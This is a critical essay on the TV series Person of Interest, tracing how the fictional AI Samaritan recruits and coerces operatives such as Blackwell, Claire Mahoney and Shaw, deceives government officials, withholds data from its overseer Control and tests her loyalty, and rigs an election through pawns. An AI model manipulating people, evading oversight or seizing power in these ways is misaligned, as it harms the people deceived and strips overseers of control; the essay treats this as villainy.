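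Oshiro, reviewing the series in the middle of season 4, thought that Greer cared about control, not peace. Greer certainly wanted the world controlled, but if he had wanted to control it himself, he would have left the room where he died. He knows more about Samaritan than any of its other operatives do, and as far as anyone can tell, he could have refused. He dies as Decima's agents had always died, to keep an enemy from getting what it needed, though there is no suggestion of a payout in his case.

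Greer was right that Finch hadn't told the Machine the password. But the Machine had guessed it from what it knew of Finch, and could have released the virus in Finch's voice if Finch had died. Greer lost his life because he underestimated the Machine, even though he had told Finch that nobody could overestimate an AI.

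## Jeff Blackwell, hired by Samaritan through a job offer

Jeff Blackwell (Josh Close) is a paroled ex-convict who only wanted a steady job, unlike Greer, who handed power to Samaritan knowing what it was. Blackwell appears in five episodes of season 5. In the first he is painting a house, and in the last, which aired six weeks later, he leads an armed attack on the Machine's base.

### One number among thirty

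In "SNAFU" (May 9, 2016), the newly rebuilt Machine gives Finch thirty numbers at once, most of them useless. One belongs to a teenager who phoned in a bomb threat to get out of a math test, and another to an actor who shoots somebody in a play. Many of the others belong to people who are already dead, and a few to fictional characters. Blackwell is also on the list, so Reese watches him at work. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Blackwell killed someone in a car accident in the early 2000s, went to prison for manslaughter and was paroled in November 2014. TVmaze's *SNAFU Recap* adds that he was driving drunk. Since his release, he has found only menial, badly paid work. Reese decides that Blackwell has straightened his life out and that the number is another glitch. Finch wants more information before Reese leaves, but the Machine soon turns on the team, which diverts their attention.

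Reese may not have missed anything. SpoilerTV counted Blackwell as a legitimate number because of what happens to him at the end of the episode, but the Machine had lost its sense of time and may have listed him for the crash twelve years earlier. Nobody had offered Blackwell anything yet when Reese was watching him. Reese usually follows a person for several days, which might have led him to the recruiter, but he had more than twenty other names to check.

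Blackwell meets Mona (LaChanze) at an employment center, where he asks for a permanent job. She already knows about his record and says the position is his if he wants it. He offers to take a personality test, but she tells him he has a lot of potential. "You need a purpose," she says. "More specifically, you need a job."

Finch said the same thing to Reese in the pilot, and SpoilerTV's reviewer wondered whether the echo was too obvious. The comparison is fair, because Finch was also recruiting a desperate man with blood on his hands. But Finch explained the Machine before the first case was over, and Person of Interest Wiki's *Return 0* quotes Reese thanking him in the finale for "a job. A purpose." Mona promises Blackwell a job and a purpose too, but doesn't describe either. The Machine, working properly again, watches the conversation and flags them both as threats, but nobody on the team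 goes back for Blackwell.

### From watching a detective to leading a squad

Samaritan lists Blackwell as Asset 704. His tasks get worse quickly:

| Episode | Task | What he was told | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ShotSeeker" (May 17) | Watch Fusco | Apparently just whom to watch | Keeping track of a detective who was asking about missing people |
| "ShotSeeker" | Fetch a hard drive | That it was dangerous | Suppressing a murdered chemist's research |
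| "Reassortment" (May 24) | Infect a doctor and a nurse | To kill them, in return for a new identity | Silencing them, and helping to spread an outbreak that served another plan |
| "The Day the World Went Away" (May 31) | Shoot Finch | To kill him | Removing the Machine's builder |
| "return 0" (June 21) | Attack the subway base | Presumably to destroy what was there | Destroying the Machine while Samaritan's backup escaped |

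The hard drive belonged to Krupa Naik, a doctoral student who had found a way to keep fresh produce edible for two years longer. She meant to license the method to a charity that fights hunger. Samaritan has her killed and makes the police's gunshot detectors classify the shots as firecrackers. When her classmate Mary Mulhall offers to hand over a backup of the research, a gunman shoots Mulhall too. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 505*, Blackwell drives the van in which this gunman escapes. Blackwell then searches Mulhall's apartment for the drive, but Root finds it first and sends the research to fifteen scientific journals.

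Even Root and Finch can't work out why Samaritan wanted the research suppressed, and Blackwell, who was told only to fetch a dangerous object, had no chance of doing so. The suppression fits badly with Greer's later claim that Samaritan is tackling world hunger.

### The outbreak

"Reassortment" is named after the way two flu viruses can swap genes and produce a new strain. James Ko goes into hospital with avian flu, and Samaritan uses the hospital's computer system, which it controls, to get the staff to inject him with live human flu virus. The resulting strain is as deadly as the avian flu and as contagious as the human one. Ko dies and the hospital goes into quarantine. Ko may have been an operative. SpoilerTV's reviewer thought that a man on the phone with him sounded like Lambert, and concluded that Ko had sacrificed himself willingly, while TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S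 05 E 08* calls him an unwitting pawn.

Blackwell's targets are a doctor and a nurse who have been asking about faults in the computer system. He gets past the quarantine with syringes of infected blood. Fusco has found more than a dozen bodies in a tunnel and suspects Blackwell of the killings. He stops Blackwell from injecting the doctor, but Blackwell injects Fusco and the nurse instead and escapes. Root and the Machine find a cure in time to save both, though the nurse's kidneys never recover.

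Finch rightly thinks an epidemic is an excessive way to kill two people, even for Samaritan. Mona tells Blackwell afterwards that he has accomplished his mission, although both targets are alive. Samaritan wanted the outbreak to frighten people into giving DNA samples, so that it could find those with genes that protect against certain diseases. This is supposedly to give everyone the same chance of surviving. SpoilerTV's reviewer expected a cull, and The A.V. Club's *A dangerous outbreak and breakout of prison ramp up the pressure* also asked what would happen to those Samaritan judged unfit.

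Blackwell is naturally immune to avian flu, and according to TV Tropes, Samaritan chose him for that reason. It must already have had his genetic information, perhaps from prison. Nobody tells him he is immune until he has carried the virus through a hospital. So he went in either believing it might kill him or not having thought about the danger, and his employers were content with either.

### Why he takes the job and keeps it

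Mona is useful to Samaritan because she is a person. A parolee might be suspicious of a stranger's text offering money, but he goes to an employment center to meet someone like Mona, who has read his file. Blackwell can also report and complain to her, so he has no reason to ask whether she answers to anyone else. Wilson played the same role for Cole and Shaw when they worked for the government.

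Blackwell's poor job prospects make him much easier for Samaritan to recruit. Samaritan puts his IQ at 153, yet he paints houses for the minimum wage because employers see his criminal record first. In "Reassortment", he meets his former girlfriend in a restaurant and tries to show her that he is putting his life back together. She doesn't believe it will last, since so many ex-convicts go back to prison. By this point, only Mona has told him he has a future.

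The early tasks also resemble work for an employer who is shady but not murderous. Private detectives watch people, and someone who wants a hard drive back might send a man to get it. Blackwell only has to decide whether each job is much worse than the last, so he never has to decide all at once whether to become a killer for an unknown employer. The Machine also gave Root instructions one at a time, but she knew they came from the Machine and had crossed the country to find it.

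When Blackwell begins to object, his employers threaten to frame him for a robbery and send him back to prison unless he goes to the hospital. A court wouldn't need much persuading, because he had originally received seven years and got five more for stabbing another inmate. He had also entered Mulhall's apartment illegally on Samaritan's orders, and each task he completed gave Samaritan more to use against him.

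Reviewers sympathized with him at this stage. The A.V. Club wrote that he had left one prison for another and would have less and less choice. Church (2016), in *Person of Interest Season 5 Episodes 7 & 8 Review*, called him "a much more reluctant cog" than most of Samaritan's agents. A viewer on MetaFilter was relieved to see an agent question an order, because so many strangers in the series seemed ready to kill a colleague as soon as Samaritan told them to.

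### What Root told him

Root, who had earlier given Blackwell a chance to ask questions, catches him in Mulhall's apartment. He attacks her and she draws a gun. In TVmaze's *ShotSeeker Recap*, he says that his boss is paying him to recover the drive and that he knows nothing about a murder or what is on the drive. He also says he is not going back to jail. As the police pull up outside, Root tells him that he works for Samaritan and that whatever they have told him is a lie, then leaves. She later tells Finch that she expects to see Blackwell again.

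Root's warning told Blackwell little beyond the name "Samaritan", which would mean nothing to a house painter. He also had no obvious reason to believe an armed stranger who said his employer was lying to him. Root was in a hurry, but the team could have looked for him later and explained the rest. However, Finch was unlikely to tell one of Samaritan's operatives about the AIs when he was still keeping them secret even from Fusco.

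In "Reassortment", Blackwell tells Mona that a "crazy lady" mentioned Samaritan. It seems this will get him killed, but Mona promotes him and tells him more about the plan. This is a clever way to treat an employee with doubts, since hearing about the plan from Mona makes Root's warning seem like something he already knew. It also makes Blackwell an insider, with more to lose if he leaves.

Person of Interest Wiki says that despite all his tasks for Samaritan, Blackwell "is not aware of its real nature". That seems right if it means that he doesn't know Samaritan is an AI. But after "Reassortment" he knows that he works for an organization called Samaritan, that it can start an epidemic and promise him a new identity, that it uses epidemics to collect DNA, and that it ordered him to murder two hospital workers.

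### "Just a job"

The missing fact would have made little difference to what he did. A nurse with a deadly virus in her blood is in the same danger whoever sent the man with the syringe. Blackwell's ignorance excuses him for watching Fusco and probably for looking for the hard drive. It is a weaker excuse for driving the van, if he did drive it, because his passenger had just shot a woman and was running from the police. He could have believed he was collecting a burglar, but he could also have questioned that. His ignorance does not excuse what he did at the hospital, where he knew what the syringes were for.

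The threat of prison is a better defense. Blackwell had served twelve years, so he had good reason to dread a false conviction, and Samaritan could certainly have arranged one. But he was weighing his freedom against two other people's lives, and nobody had ordered him to infect Fusco, whom he injected to get away.

Blackwell also did not commit the most serious crime he is suspected of, the killing of the people in the tunnel. In ".exe", Fusco blames him for it while talking to Martin LeRoux, an FBI agent who secretly works for Samaritan. LeRoux, who killed them himself, corrects Fusco.

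By "The Day the World Went Away", Blackwell has become a sniper. He is waiting for Finch, but Root, who had tried to warn Blackwell, sees him and swerves, and the bullet hits her. She dies in hospital. The writers had spent three episodes making him a believable employee, but here they mostly needed somebody to shoot Root. The series doesn't explain how a house painter learned to shoot like that or, more importantly, how he became willing to kill. Two episodes earlier, his employers had to threaten him before he would kill anyone, and in the finale he is giving other gunmen orders. He may have decided that he had nothing left to save, or discovered that he was good at the work and liked the pay.

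In "return 0", Blackwell gets onto the subway car that is carrying the Machine to safety and shoots Shaw in the arm before Fusco knocks him out. Shaw recognizes Blackwell's gun as the one that killed Root. The Machine stops her from shooting him by passing on something Root had wanted to tell her, that if Shaw were a shape, she would be a straight line, an arrow. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 13* complains that neither Shaw nor Fusco takes away the knife strapped to Blackwell's leg. He stabs Fusco twice and escapes.

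A week later, with Samaritan destroyed, Shaw finds Blackwell packing rolls of gold coins into a suitcase. He tells her he was just doing a job. She says that a few years ago she would have killed him without a thought, but she has since met some good people who taught her the value of life. Blackwell answers that those people wouldn't want her to kill him. "You're right," she says. "But they're all dead." She shoots him twice in the chest, and he is the last person to die in the series.

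Shaw is in an awkward position to judge Blackwell's excuse, since she also killed people for a living without asking who chose them, though her government had at least told her they were terrorists. The Machine's hired snipers have the same excuse, and nobody comes looking for them.

Shaw's reply to Blackwell isn't quite true either. Finch is alive, though she doesn't know it, and so is Fusco, whom she goes to see next. The team's principles didn't end with the deaths of Reese and Root, and Finch had refused to kill Congressman McCourt when far more was at stake. Unlike in her years with Cole, Shaw hears this target out and even admits that he has a point.

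Blackwell deserved punishment for Root's murder, but by the time Shaw killed him, Samaritan no longer existed and he was trying to leave town, so his death protected nobody from it. He should have gone to prison, which had frightened him so much in Mulhall's apartment. Shaw could have told Fusco, a police detective still recovering from the stab wound Blackwell gave him, where to find Blackwell.

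## Samaritan's attempts to convert Claire Mahoney and Sameen Shaw

Samaritan tried to convert Claire Mahoney (Quinn Shephard), a college student, and Shaw, its prisoner after the gunfight at the stock exchange. Nobody had asked Blackwell to admire Samaritan, and he never found out what it was. Claire joined Samaritan and came to believe in it, while Shaw spent most of a year refusing.

### The nautilus puzzle

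Claire is the number in "Nautilus" (season 4, September 30, 2014). She is a prodigy who once beat three chess computers in simultaneous matches, but she fell apart after her parents died in a road accident. Her student adviser feared that she would attempt suicide, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney*, while The A.V. Club understood that she already had. She has dropped her classes to play an online game that began with a picture of a nautilus shell on an obscure message board, captioned "If you seek enlightenment, be the first to walk through the chambers."

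Data hidden in the picture started players on a trail through New York, which PuzzCulture's *Puzzles in Pop Culture* follows clue by clue:

1. A lost-dog poster carries what looks like a phone number. It is really a multiplication, and the answer gives the coordinates of a street in Harlem.
2. A mural there is a Bongard problem, in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two sets of diagrams. The missing diagram looks like an arch in Central Park.
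3. Near the arch, some street banners line up to form a shell, but only for someone standing in the middle of the traffic. The traffic lights pictured below it are Braille for "184th and 3rd".
4. In a biker bar at that corner, the letters around a painted skull are the notes of "New York, New York", which sends the player to the top of a skyscraper.

The clues test for skill, but the game also selects for isolation. Only the first person to finish can win, so Claire treats everyone she meets as a rival and threatens some of them with a gun. A player with friends might also have talked to one of them before walking into traffic. The game also selects for people who will break the law. While playing, Claire hacks into Silverpool, a private military company, and steals evidence of a cover-up.

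Claire's theft is real work for Samaritan, although no one has hired her yet and she thinks she is playing a game. Silverpool had been developing a threat-detection network that would have competed with Samaritan's own. Samaritan later leaks the stolen files to the press, Silverpool comes under investigation for war crimes, and the network project ends. The person who puts up the game's clues knows even less than Claire, and tells Shaw that an anonymous source pays for the work.

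Silverpool's gunmen chase Claire across Manhattan. Finch catches up with her on the observation deck of 30 Rockefeller Plaza and warns her that the intelligence behind the game will try to recruit her. He says she should try to find her own discipline before accepting someone else's. Claire leaves for the last clue anyway. Root has reminded Finch that people make their own choices, and he stops trying to protect her. But Claire's choice is uninformed, because Finch doesn't explain that Samaritan is an AI until they meet again months later.

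The trail ends at a switch with cut wires on the roof of the Octagon, a building on Roosevelt Island. Silverpool's men corner Claire there. She is about to give up when an unseen sniper kills them, and she finds a phone with a message from Samaritan: "I will protect you now."

Claire needed protection only because the game had led her to rob Silverpool. Samaritan could presumably have dealt with the gunmen earlier, but a last-minute rescue was much more likely to win her over. Its promise of protection may also be unreliable. Yasin Said, another winner of the game, writes software for an anonymous company. In "Control-Alt-Delete" (season 4, January 13, 2015), a government squad hunts him as a suspected terrorist until Control kills him.

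The A.V. Club thought Claire could easily have joined Finch's team, whose members were also lost people who needed a purpose, but that she was looking for an answer and "Samaritan replied first". Timing mattered, but Finch spoke to her before Samaritan's message arrived. He could only warn her, while Samaritan had promised her enlightenment through the game and was about to save her life.

### The real puzzle behind it

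The writers drew on Cicada 3301. A week before the episode aired, Plageman said in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014) that he was "particularly fascinated by the subject underneath it" and told readers to look up Cicada 3301 online. An anonymous group posted three sets of puzzles under that name between 2012 and 2014, saying it was looking for highly intelligent people. Like the nautilus game, the puzzles combined images containing hidden data with paper signs in the streets, and drew on music and codes.

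WNYC's *Meet the Teenage Codebreaker Who Helped Solve the Cicada 3301 Internet Puzzle* describes Cicada 3301's first message as bait for people who break codes for fun, and says companies and governments have also recruited through puzzles. The method therefore already existed, and the series added the AI, the gunmen and the crime that the winner commits along the way.

The real group seems to have cared more about what its recruits believed. Marcus Wanner, who solved the 2013 puzzle, said the group then asked solvers about privacy, censorship and freedom of information, and invited only those with satisfactory answers to a private forum. Nobody in "Nautilus" asks Claire what she believes. She wants her life to mean something again but has no particular cause, so Samaritan can give her one after she has won.

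### The school

By "Q&A" (season 4, February 17, 2015), Claire has committed to Samaritan's cause. She hides the words "You Were Right" in another lost-dog poster, and when Finch comes to meet her, a sniper shoots her through the shoulder. Finch takes her to a mortuary and removes the bullet. She tells him her employers steal data and kill people, and that her work for them led to the death of an innocent man, Charles Wynn. She says she has escaped with a drive containing Samaritan's source code, and she wants Finch to plug it into his laptop.

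Finch is suspicious. He thinks the drive might lead Samaritan to his friends, and he finds that Wynn apparently died in an ordinary car accident. Claire replies that if she is telling the truth and he walks out, he is leaving her to Samaritan, which persuades him to stay. Before he has plugged in the drive, a security guard forces them to leave. On the way out, she calls him Harold, a name he never gave her, and then points a gun at him.

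Claire's orders are to bring Finch in if he sees through her story. Instead, she takes him to a charter school that Samaritan has built for poor children. She says Samaritan wants to save people, not subjugate them, and that it is improving education and reducing shortages of food and water. She believes Finch will make the right choice once he has seen this.

Claire's argument is simpler and more attractive than Greer's case against human rulers. The school exists and the children in it are better off, which Finch doesn't dispute. He asks what will happen if he refuses, and four armed agents appear. He then says that Samaritan's way seems efficient, but that Samaritan was willing to have Claire shot to convince him, and he asks how far it would go to make the children believe.

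This is a good reply because it uses Claire's own shoulder wound as evidence. It doesn't prove that the school is harmful, and Samaritan might run it very well. But Claire has presented Samaritan's offer as a choice, and the gunmen show that Finch isn't free to refuse it. The children would find it even harder to refuse because, unlike Finch, they can't know that Samaritan is involved.

Claire gives up and tells the agents to take Finch away. Root shoots all four dead, puts another bullet in Claire and leaves with him. Afterwards, Claire apologises to Greer for trying to convert Finch instead of delivering him. When she adds that the sniper was supposed to miss and that she could have died, Greer reminds her that it would have been for a good cause.

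Finch was therefore right about Samaritan, and he didn't know the worst of it, since Claire had agreed only to a near miss. The sniper may have made a mistake. But a real wound made her story far more believable, and Greer doesn't treat it as an error. Claire now knows what her life is worth to the people she works for, and there is no sign that she leaves them. (She doesn't appear again.)

The A.V. Club pointed out that Claire tries to recruit Finch the way Samaritan recruited her, by approaching him when he is most vulnerable. In its view, she mistakes physical vulnerability for mental vulnerability. Finch's life is in danger and he has recently lost Shaw, but he isn't looking for a purpose, because opposing Samaritan already gives him one.

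### Seven thousand false escapes

Shaw has no such gap for Samaritan to fill, because she already has friends she was ready to die for. Her captors want her to reveal the Machine's location and serve as an asset. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 04* quotes their offer to show her "the face of a god" or else wipe her slate clean.

Most of "6,741" (season 5, May 16, 2016) takes place in a simulation run on Shaw in the hospital where she is held. In it, surgeons put a chip in the base of her skull. She fights her way out of the hospital, leaves its island by boat and reaches New York, where Root finds her and cuts out the chip. They spend the night together. The team then captures Greer and discovers a drive in his arm that seems to hold a kill switch for Samaritan. Greer tells Shaw that he allowed all of this to happen and that the drive will lead Samaritan to the Machine. She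 kills him, and then Reese. When Root reaches her, Shaw says she can no longer control herself and turns her gun on herself. The episode then cuts back to the hospital and reveals that this was the 6,741st simulation, and Greer orders the next one.

According to Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan runs these simulations through chips and electrodes, using its predictions of how Shaw will act. It lets her "escape" and waits to see whether she will lead it to the Machine. A simulation stops only when she dies or has no more information to give, no matter how many of Samaritan's people she kills.

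The chip in the story also gives Shaw a reason to distrust herself. Reese says it was only a placebo, but she keeps having convulsions after Root removes it, and Greer tells her that his people broke her without it. The episode misleads viewers in the same way. Uproxx's *Shaw and Root reunite on a powerful ‘Person of Interest’* noted how neatly it suggests that Greer has released a reprogrammed assassin, which is plausible enough to distract viewers from the possibility that nothing on screen is real.

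Nolan called the episode a companion piece to "If-Then-Else", but Shaw experiences every one of her simulations, while the Machine's take seconds and nobody has to live through them. According to the wiki, Shaw's run in real time and the first 6,741 took nine months at most. That is about 25 a day, which leaves less than an hour for each even if she never rests, and the one in the episode includes a night in New York. The real-time claim can't be quite right, so Samaritan must be able to make an hour feel much longer.

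### Why she kills herself

Shaw tells the simulated Root that during the worst of her captivity, thinking of her was a "safe place" where she could stay calm. Samaritan has made that place dangerous, because each time Shaw reaches Root she may be leading Samaritan to the Machine, and she fears she will kill Root. Telltale TV explains that Shaw always ends the simulations by killing herself because she can't kill Root. This is her only way to refuse, since Samaritan controls everything else in the simulation but has to start again if she dies.

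Shaw may be resisting in another way too. Fusco and the team's subway base are missing from "6,741", and SpoilerTV (2016) concluded that Samaritan didn't know about either and that Shaw's mind was refusing to give them up. This is convincing for the base, the secret Samaritan most wants, but less so for Fusco, since Martine Rousseau had questioned him while hunting for Shaw. Mark Oshiro of Mark Watches enjoyed how Shaw's captors measure progress by how long each of them lasts before she kills them. In simulation 6,741, Greer survives an hour longer than usual.

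### Outings with Greer and Lambert

When the simulations fail, Greer tries to persuade Shaw to accept Samaritan's view of right and wrong. In "A More Perfect Union" (season 5, May 23, 2016), he takes her on what he calls a field trip. She also meets Gabriel, the boy through whom Samaritan speaks, who describes what Samaritan can do in apocalyptic terms. The outing turns out to be another manipulation of her mind. Person of Interest Wiki calls it virtual and says that only a later trip, with Lambert, was real.

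That trip comes in "QSO" (season 5, May 24, 2016). Lambert tells Shaw to kill an innocent woman, and she does it because she assumes the woman isn't real. He then tells her it wasn't a simulation. Samaritan has finally got her to obey an order, but only by convincing her that her actions have no consequences. She is no closer to believing in Samaritan, and learning that the woman was real nearly makes her kill herself for real. She stops because Root gets a message to her through Samaritan's own radio equipment.

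Greer has made his case almost impossible to prove to Shaw, because Samaritan has already put her through thousands of convincing simulations. Claire could walk into a school and believe what she saw because she had no reason to think anyone had faked it. If Greer took Shaw to the same school, she would have good reason to think the children were part of another simulation.

### What the simulations leave behind

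Shaw breaks out in "Reassortment" (season 5, May 24, 2016) and finds herself in a jail in Johannesburg. Lambert catches up with her and tells her that she is in another simulation. He may hope that she will give up, but if she believes him, she has little reason to spare him, and she kills him. By then, she has gone through 7,053 simulations.

Plageman confirmed in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Preview Finch's Big Turn, Episode 100's Action Sequence* (2016) that Shaw's escape is real. Nolan thought the distance from South Africa might be a smaller obstacle than "the induced psychosis of being forced to kill herself 7,000 times". She returns to New York and hunts Samaritan's agents there, still unsure whether any of it is happening.

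Root finds Shaw in "Sotto Voce" (season 5, May 30, 2016). Shaw tries to drive her away by claiming that she always killed Root in the simulations, which TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 9* lists as a blatant lie. When that doesn't work, Shaw threatens to shoot herself. Root can't prove that she is real, since a simulated Root would insist on it too, so she points a gun at her own head and says that if Shaw dies, they both will. In the simulations, Shaw had always killed herself to keep Root safe, but now her suicide would lead to Root's death. She puts the gun down, still unsure whether the scene is real.

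Shaw's friends can't be sure of her either. Michael Emerson told Give Me My Remote that for Finch, her return was like having a relative he thought was dead turn up again, "only they're not quite right". Samaritan never learns from her where the Machine is, but for a while it damages the trust between her and her friends.

### Why obedience is not enough

Samaritan can control some operatives, such as Blackwell, with money and threats, even if they don't believe in it. Threats don't work on Shaw because she would rather die than give up Root. Samaritan can get the Machine's location from her only if she wants to reveal it or doesn't realise she is doing so, so it tries both to convert her and to trick her with false escapes.

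Claire's job also requires belief. Blackwell could have carried a drive to Finch, but he could hardly have argued for Samaritan as Claire does, because she means what she says. She keeps serving it even after it nearly gets her killed, and nobody is threatening her with prison.

Samaritan may have a larger reason for trying to convert people. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it wants to arrange the world so that humanity works as efficiently as possible, and it eliminates people who refuse. It can hardly use armed force to control everyone, and it wouldn't need to force people who share its aims. Children who grow up in its schools might never think of refusing.

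Belief also has a disadvantage for Samaritan, because believers form their own ideas about what the cause needs. Claire had orders to bring Finch in and was holding him at gunpoint, but she took him to the school because she was sure he would see what she saw. That gave Root a chance to rescue him. A frightened employee would probably have taken him straight to Greer.

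## Officials and bystanders steered by Samaritan

Samaritan also acts through people it never recruits. Claire knew she served Samaritan, and Blackwell at least knew he had an employer, but most of these other people, including a man who has just lost his job and the voters of New York State, have never heard of it. Control, who runs the government's counter-terrorism programme, knows about Samaritan but thinks it works for her.

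### The hard drive

In theory, Control is better off with Samaritan than she was with the Machine, because she can question it. In "Control-Alt-Delete" (season 4, January 13, 2015), she asks a question it doesn't want to answer. The episode keeps to her point of view and leaves Finch's team in the background. TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 4 Episode 12 Review* (2015) compared this approach to the way the series had introduced Shaw.

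Control watches from an operations room at the White House as ISA agents kill three men in Detroit whom Samaritan has identified as terrorists. A fourth, Yasin Said, escapes. All four are programmers who won the Nautilus game, and according to Person of Interest Wiki, they were writing code for what looked like a multinational company. They were actually working for Samaritan, which is using the government to kill them.

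Control asks to see a hard drive that belonged to one of the men, but Travers, who represents Samaritan, refuses. When she invokes her authority, he switches Samaritan off. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI*, he will turn it back on only if she gives up the drive and continues the killings. She and her boss give in. Senator Garrison also orders Greer to hand over the drive, without success. Greer gloats that the government can have the car but not the keys.

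Control now knows that Samaritan is hiding something. She obeys it because Northern Lights has closed and she has no other source of intelligence, but she secretly sends an agent named Devon Grice to get Said's laptop. She secures his cooperation by telling him she knows he once let Shaw go. The laptop bursts into flames while Grice is telling her what is on it. Samaritan then warns her to stop investigating, and Travers gives her agents another assignment.

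She goes after Said herself. On the way, Reese and Root fire a rocket in front of her car and kidnap her to find out where Shaw is. Finch tells her about the gunfight at the stock exchange, which she hadn't known about. After her agents rescue her, she finds Said in a cabin outside Toronto. He tells her about the game and the job and says he doesn't know what the code was for, but she kills him anyway.

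In Detroit, Control can fairly say that Samaritan has deceived her. By Toronto she has seen it hide one computer's contents, destroy another and take away her agents, all of which supports Said's story. Killing him doesn't even serve her own purpose, because he is the last of the four programmers and her best witness. She visits the stock exchange only afterwards, where a guard denies that anyone has cleaned up the basement and she notices fresh paint on the walls.

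### The attack that wasn't coming

By "Asylum" (season 4, April 28, 2015), Control has turned on Samaritan. She kidnaps a woman named Shelly, who handles Samaritan's moles inside the ISA, and leaves a body in Shelly's burning car so that nobody will look for her. The A.V. Club admired the interrogation, in which Shelly gives an innocent explanation for each photograph she is shown until Control produces evidence that she was at the White House. Shelly then admits whom she works for and says that something called the Correction will happen on May 6, and Control kills her.

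In "YHWH" (season 4, May 5, 2015), Control discovers that Samaritan has forged a memo in her name. She and Grice raid a house in Washington and find a propane tank and signs that several others are missing. She asks Garrison to shut Samaritan down, but he doesn't believe that Decima would attack the country. Control secretly copies his phone during the meeting, and when Greer arrives at Fort Meade, she is waiting for him with a gun. Something Greer says convinces her that the target is the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a case on surveillance. She sends Grice to clear the building and find the bomb.

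There is no bomb, and Greer tells her that Samaritan never planned a terrorist attack. It was testing her loyalty, and she has failed. His men take her away and kill Grice. The Correction is a purge of people Samaritan thinks society would be better off without, and not all of them are officials. A Samaritan operative kills the gang leader Dominic Besson and badly wounds his rival, Carl Elias, while both are in police custody.

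Control's mistake is reasonable. After "Asylum", The A.V. Club also expected an attack on the city, and complained in advance that it would be "worthy of Michael Bay". The test is much less reasonable, because Control could pass only by ignoring a forged memo and missing propane tanks, which an official doing her job properly would investigate. Samaritan learns that she would put the country before Samaritan, but loses the person in government most likely to notice a real problem.

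Mark Oshiro of Mark Watches sees a tragic irony in Control's fall, because she had demanded agents who never questioned an order and then couldn't live up to that standard herself. Michael Cole had died for asking much milder questions than hers. Oshiro isn't sure whether her face, as she watches the killings, shows that she has understood how monstrous her own programme was or only that Samaritan has outplayed her. Root had once told Control that the Machine wanted to save her, and although Root didn't say from what, Samaritan is a plausible answer.

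Garrison has less excuse than he appears to. He doesn't know that Decima staged the bombing that persuaded him to give it the feeds, but Greer refused his direct order in January, so by May Garrison knows that the company does as it likes. Believing Control would also mean admitting that he gave the attackers their access.

### Why Samaritan speaks through a child

Samaritan approaches the president through Gabriel Hayward (Oakes Fegley), a schoolboy. In "Control-Alt-Delete", Gabriel visits Mike Richelli, the chief of staff, and asks for a meeting with the president. Richelli rolls his eyes. Gabriel tells him exactly where the stock market will close that day and how much Richelli's portfolio will fall, and both figures are right. When Gabriel returns, Richelli is much less dismissive.

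Gizmodo points out that the market does what Samaritan wants. Samaritan had crashed it the week before, so Gabriel isn't making a forecast. Richelli can't tell whether Samaritan is predicting events or causing them, though he should be more frightened if it is causing them.

A child, though an odd choice of ambassador, has advantages for Samaritan. An adult who knew the closing figure might be an insider or a crank who guessed right. Nobody would suppose that a boy had worked it out, so Richelli has to ask who is behind him. A child is also hard to threaten. In "The Cold War" (season 4, December 16, 2014), Root, who usually carries a gun, has to sit across a desk from Gabriel in an elementary school while he tells her that Samaritan will destroy the Machine. A boy of his age also has no career, debts or old loyalties that an enemy could use against Samaritan.

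Gabriel's name suits his role as Samaritan's spokesman, since the angel Gabriel carries messages from God. TVLine quotes him announcing, on Samaritan's behalf, "For I am a god." Oshiro expected the choice of a child to haunt him forever. The reviewer at Doux Reviews understood the choice but thought the actor wasn't creepy enough.

Gabriel speaks for Samaritan as Root speaks for the Machine, and he evidently knows that he is speaking for an AI. But Root was an adult who had spent years looking for the Machine before it called her. Gabriel is the hardest to blame of all the people who knowingly serve Samaritan, because he is too young to judge what he has joined or to understand what might happen to him if he refused.

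### The stolen election

The number in "Prophets" (season 4, October 21, 2014) is Simon Lee, a pollster who has never before called an election wrong. He expects his client, Governor James Murray of New York, to win 52 to 48, but Murray loses to Michelle Perez by the same margin. According to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever*, Lee goes through the data and finds that thousands of votes have apparently disappeared, and that the campaign's calls reminding people to vote reached an unprecedented number of busy signals.

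Some of these voters never got a reminder, and others voted without knowing that their votes would vanish. Samaritan didn't have to persuade them, and they had no chance to refuse because nobody had asked them for anything.

Lee takes his suspicions to the state Board of Elections. While he is there, a fired employee arrives with a gun to kill the commissioner. According to TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5*, Samaritan had picked an unstable employee and arranged his dismissal, knowing that Lee would be in a meeting with the man who fired him. Lee would have died as a bystander in a workplace shooting, and the police would have had a culprit with an obvious motive. Shaw shoots the gunman in the knees before he can kill anyone.

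Finch and Root mistake Perez for Samaritan's candidate. They discover that she worked as an escort in her twenties and try to blackmail her into resigning. Then she collapses and dies at the start of a speech. Not Just Another TV Site's *How Do You Teach A Machine To Care?* (2014) says that Martine Rousseau, Samaritan's assassin, slipped her two medicines that are deadly together, while TV Tropes attributes her death to an allergic reaction. Samaritan had wanted her running mate, Nick Dawson. Greer offers Dawson his help, and Dawson soon repeats Greer's words on television.

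Greer tells Rousseau that Samaritan has put 58 such politicians into office around the country because they have "no guts or backbone". Doux Reviews wondered whether it was scarier that blocking some phone calls could rig an election or that so many politicians were weak enough to be "unwitting pawns". Dawson apparently knows Greer only as a useful adviser. Samaritan chose Dawson because he won't use his power to send Greer away.

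Finch's team can't protect Lee openly without exposing itself, so it steers him too. Root crashes a car in front of him to make him change direction, and Finch cuts off the phone and internet in his hotel room. Once Lee is safe from the gunmen, Finch visits him under a false name and convinces him his figures were wrong. Samaritan then stops regarding him as a threat. Lee survives but thinks he has had some kind of breakdown, and his reputation may never recover.

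The team had a much better motive than Samaritan, and Lee might well have got himself killed if he had known the truth. But the team still hid the facts from him and arranged his surroundings, as Samaritan had done with the gunman. Samaritan also got most of what it wanted, because the one person who could have exposed the fraud now tells everyone it never happened.

### One good day and one bad one

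In "The Cold War," Samaritan extends the method to all of New York and creates a day without crime. Its people reach potential victims before Finch's team does, and the police arrest criminals who have long escaped them. Most New Yorkers just have an unusually good day. The trains run on time and the traffic keeps moving, according to Nerdophiles (2014).

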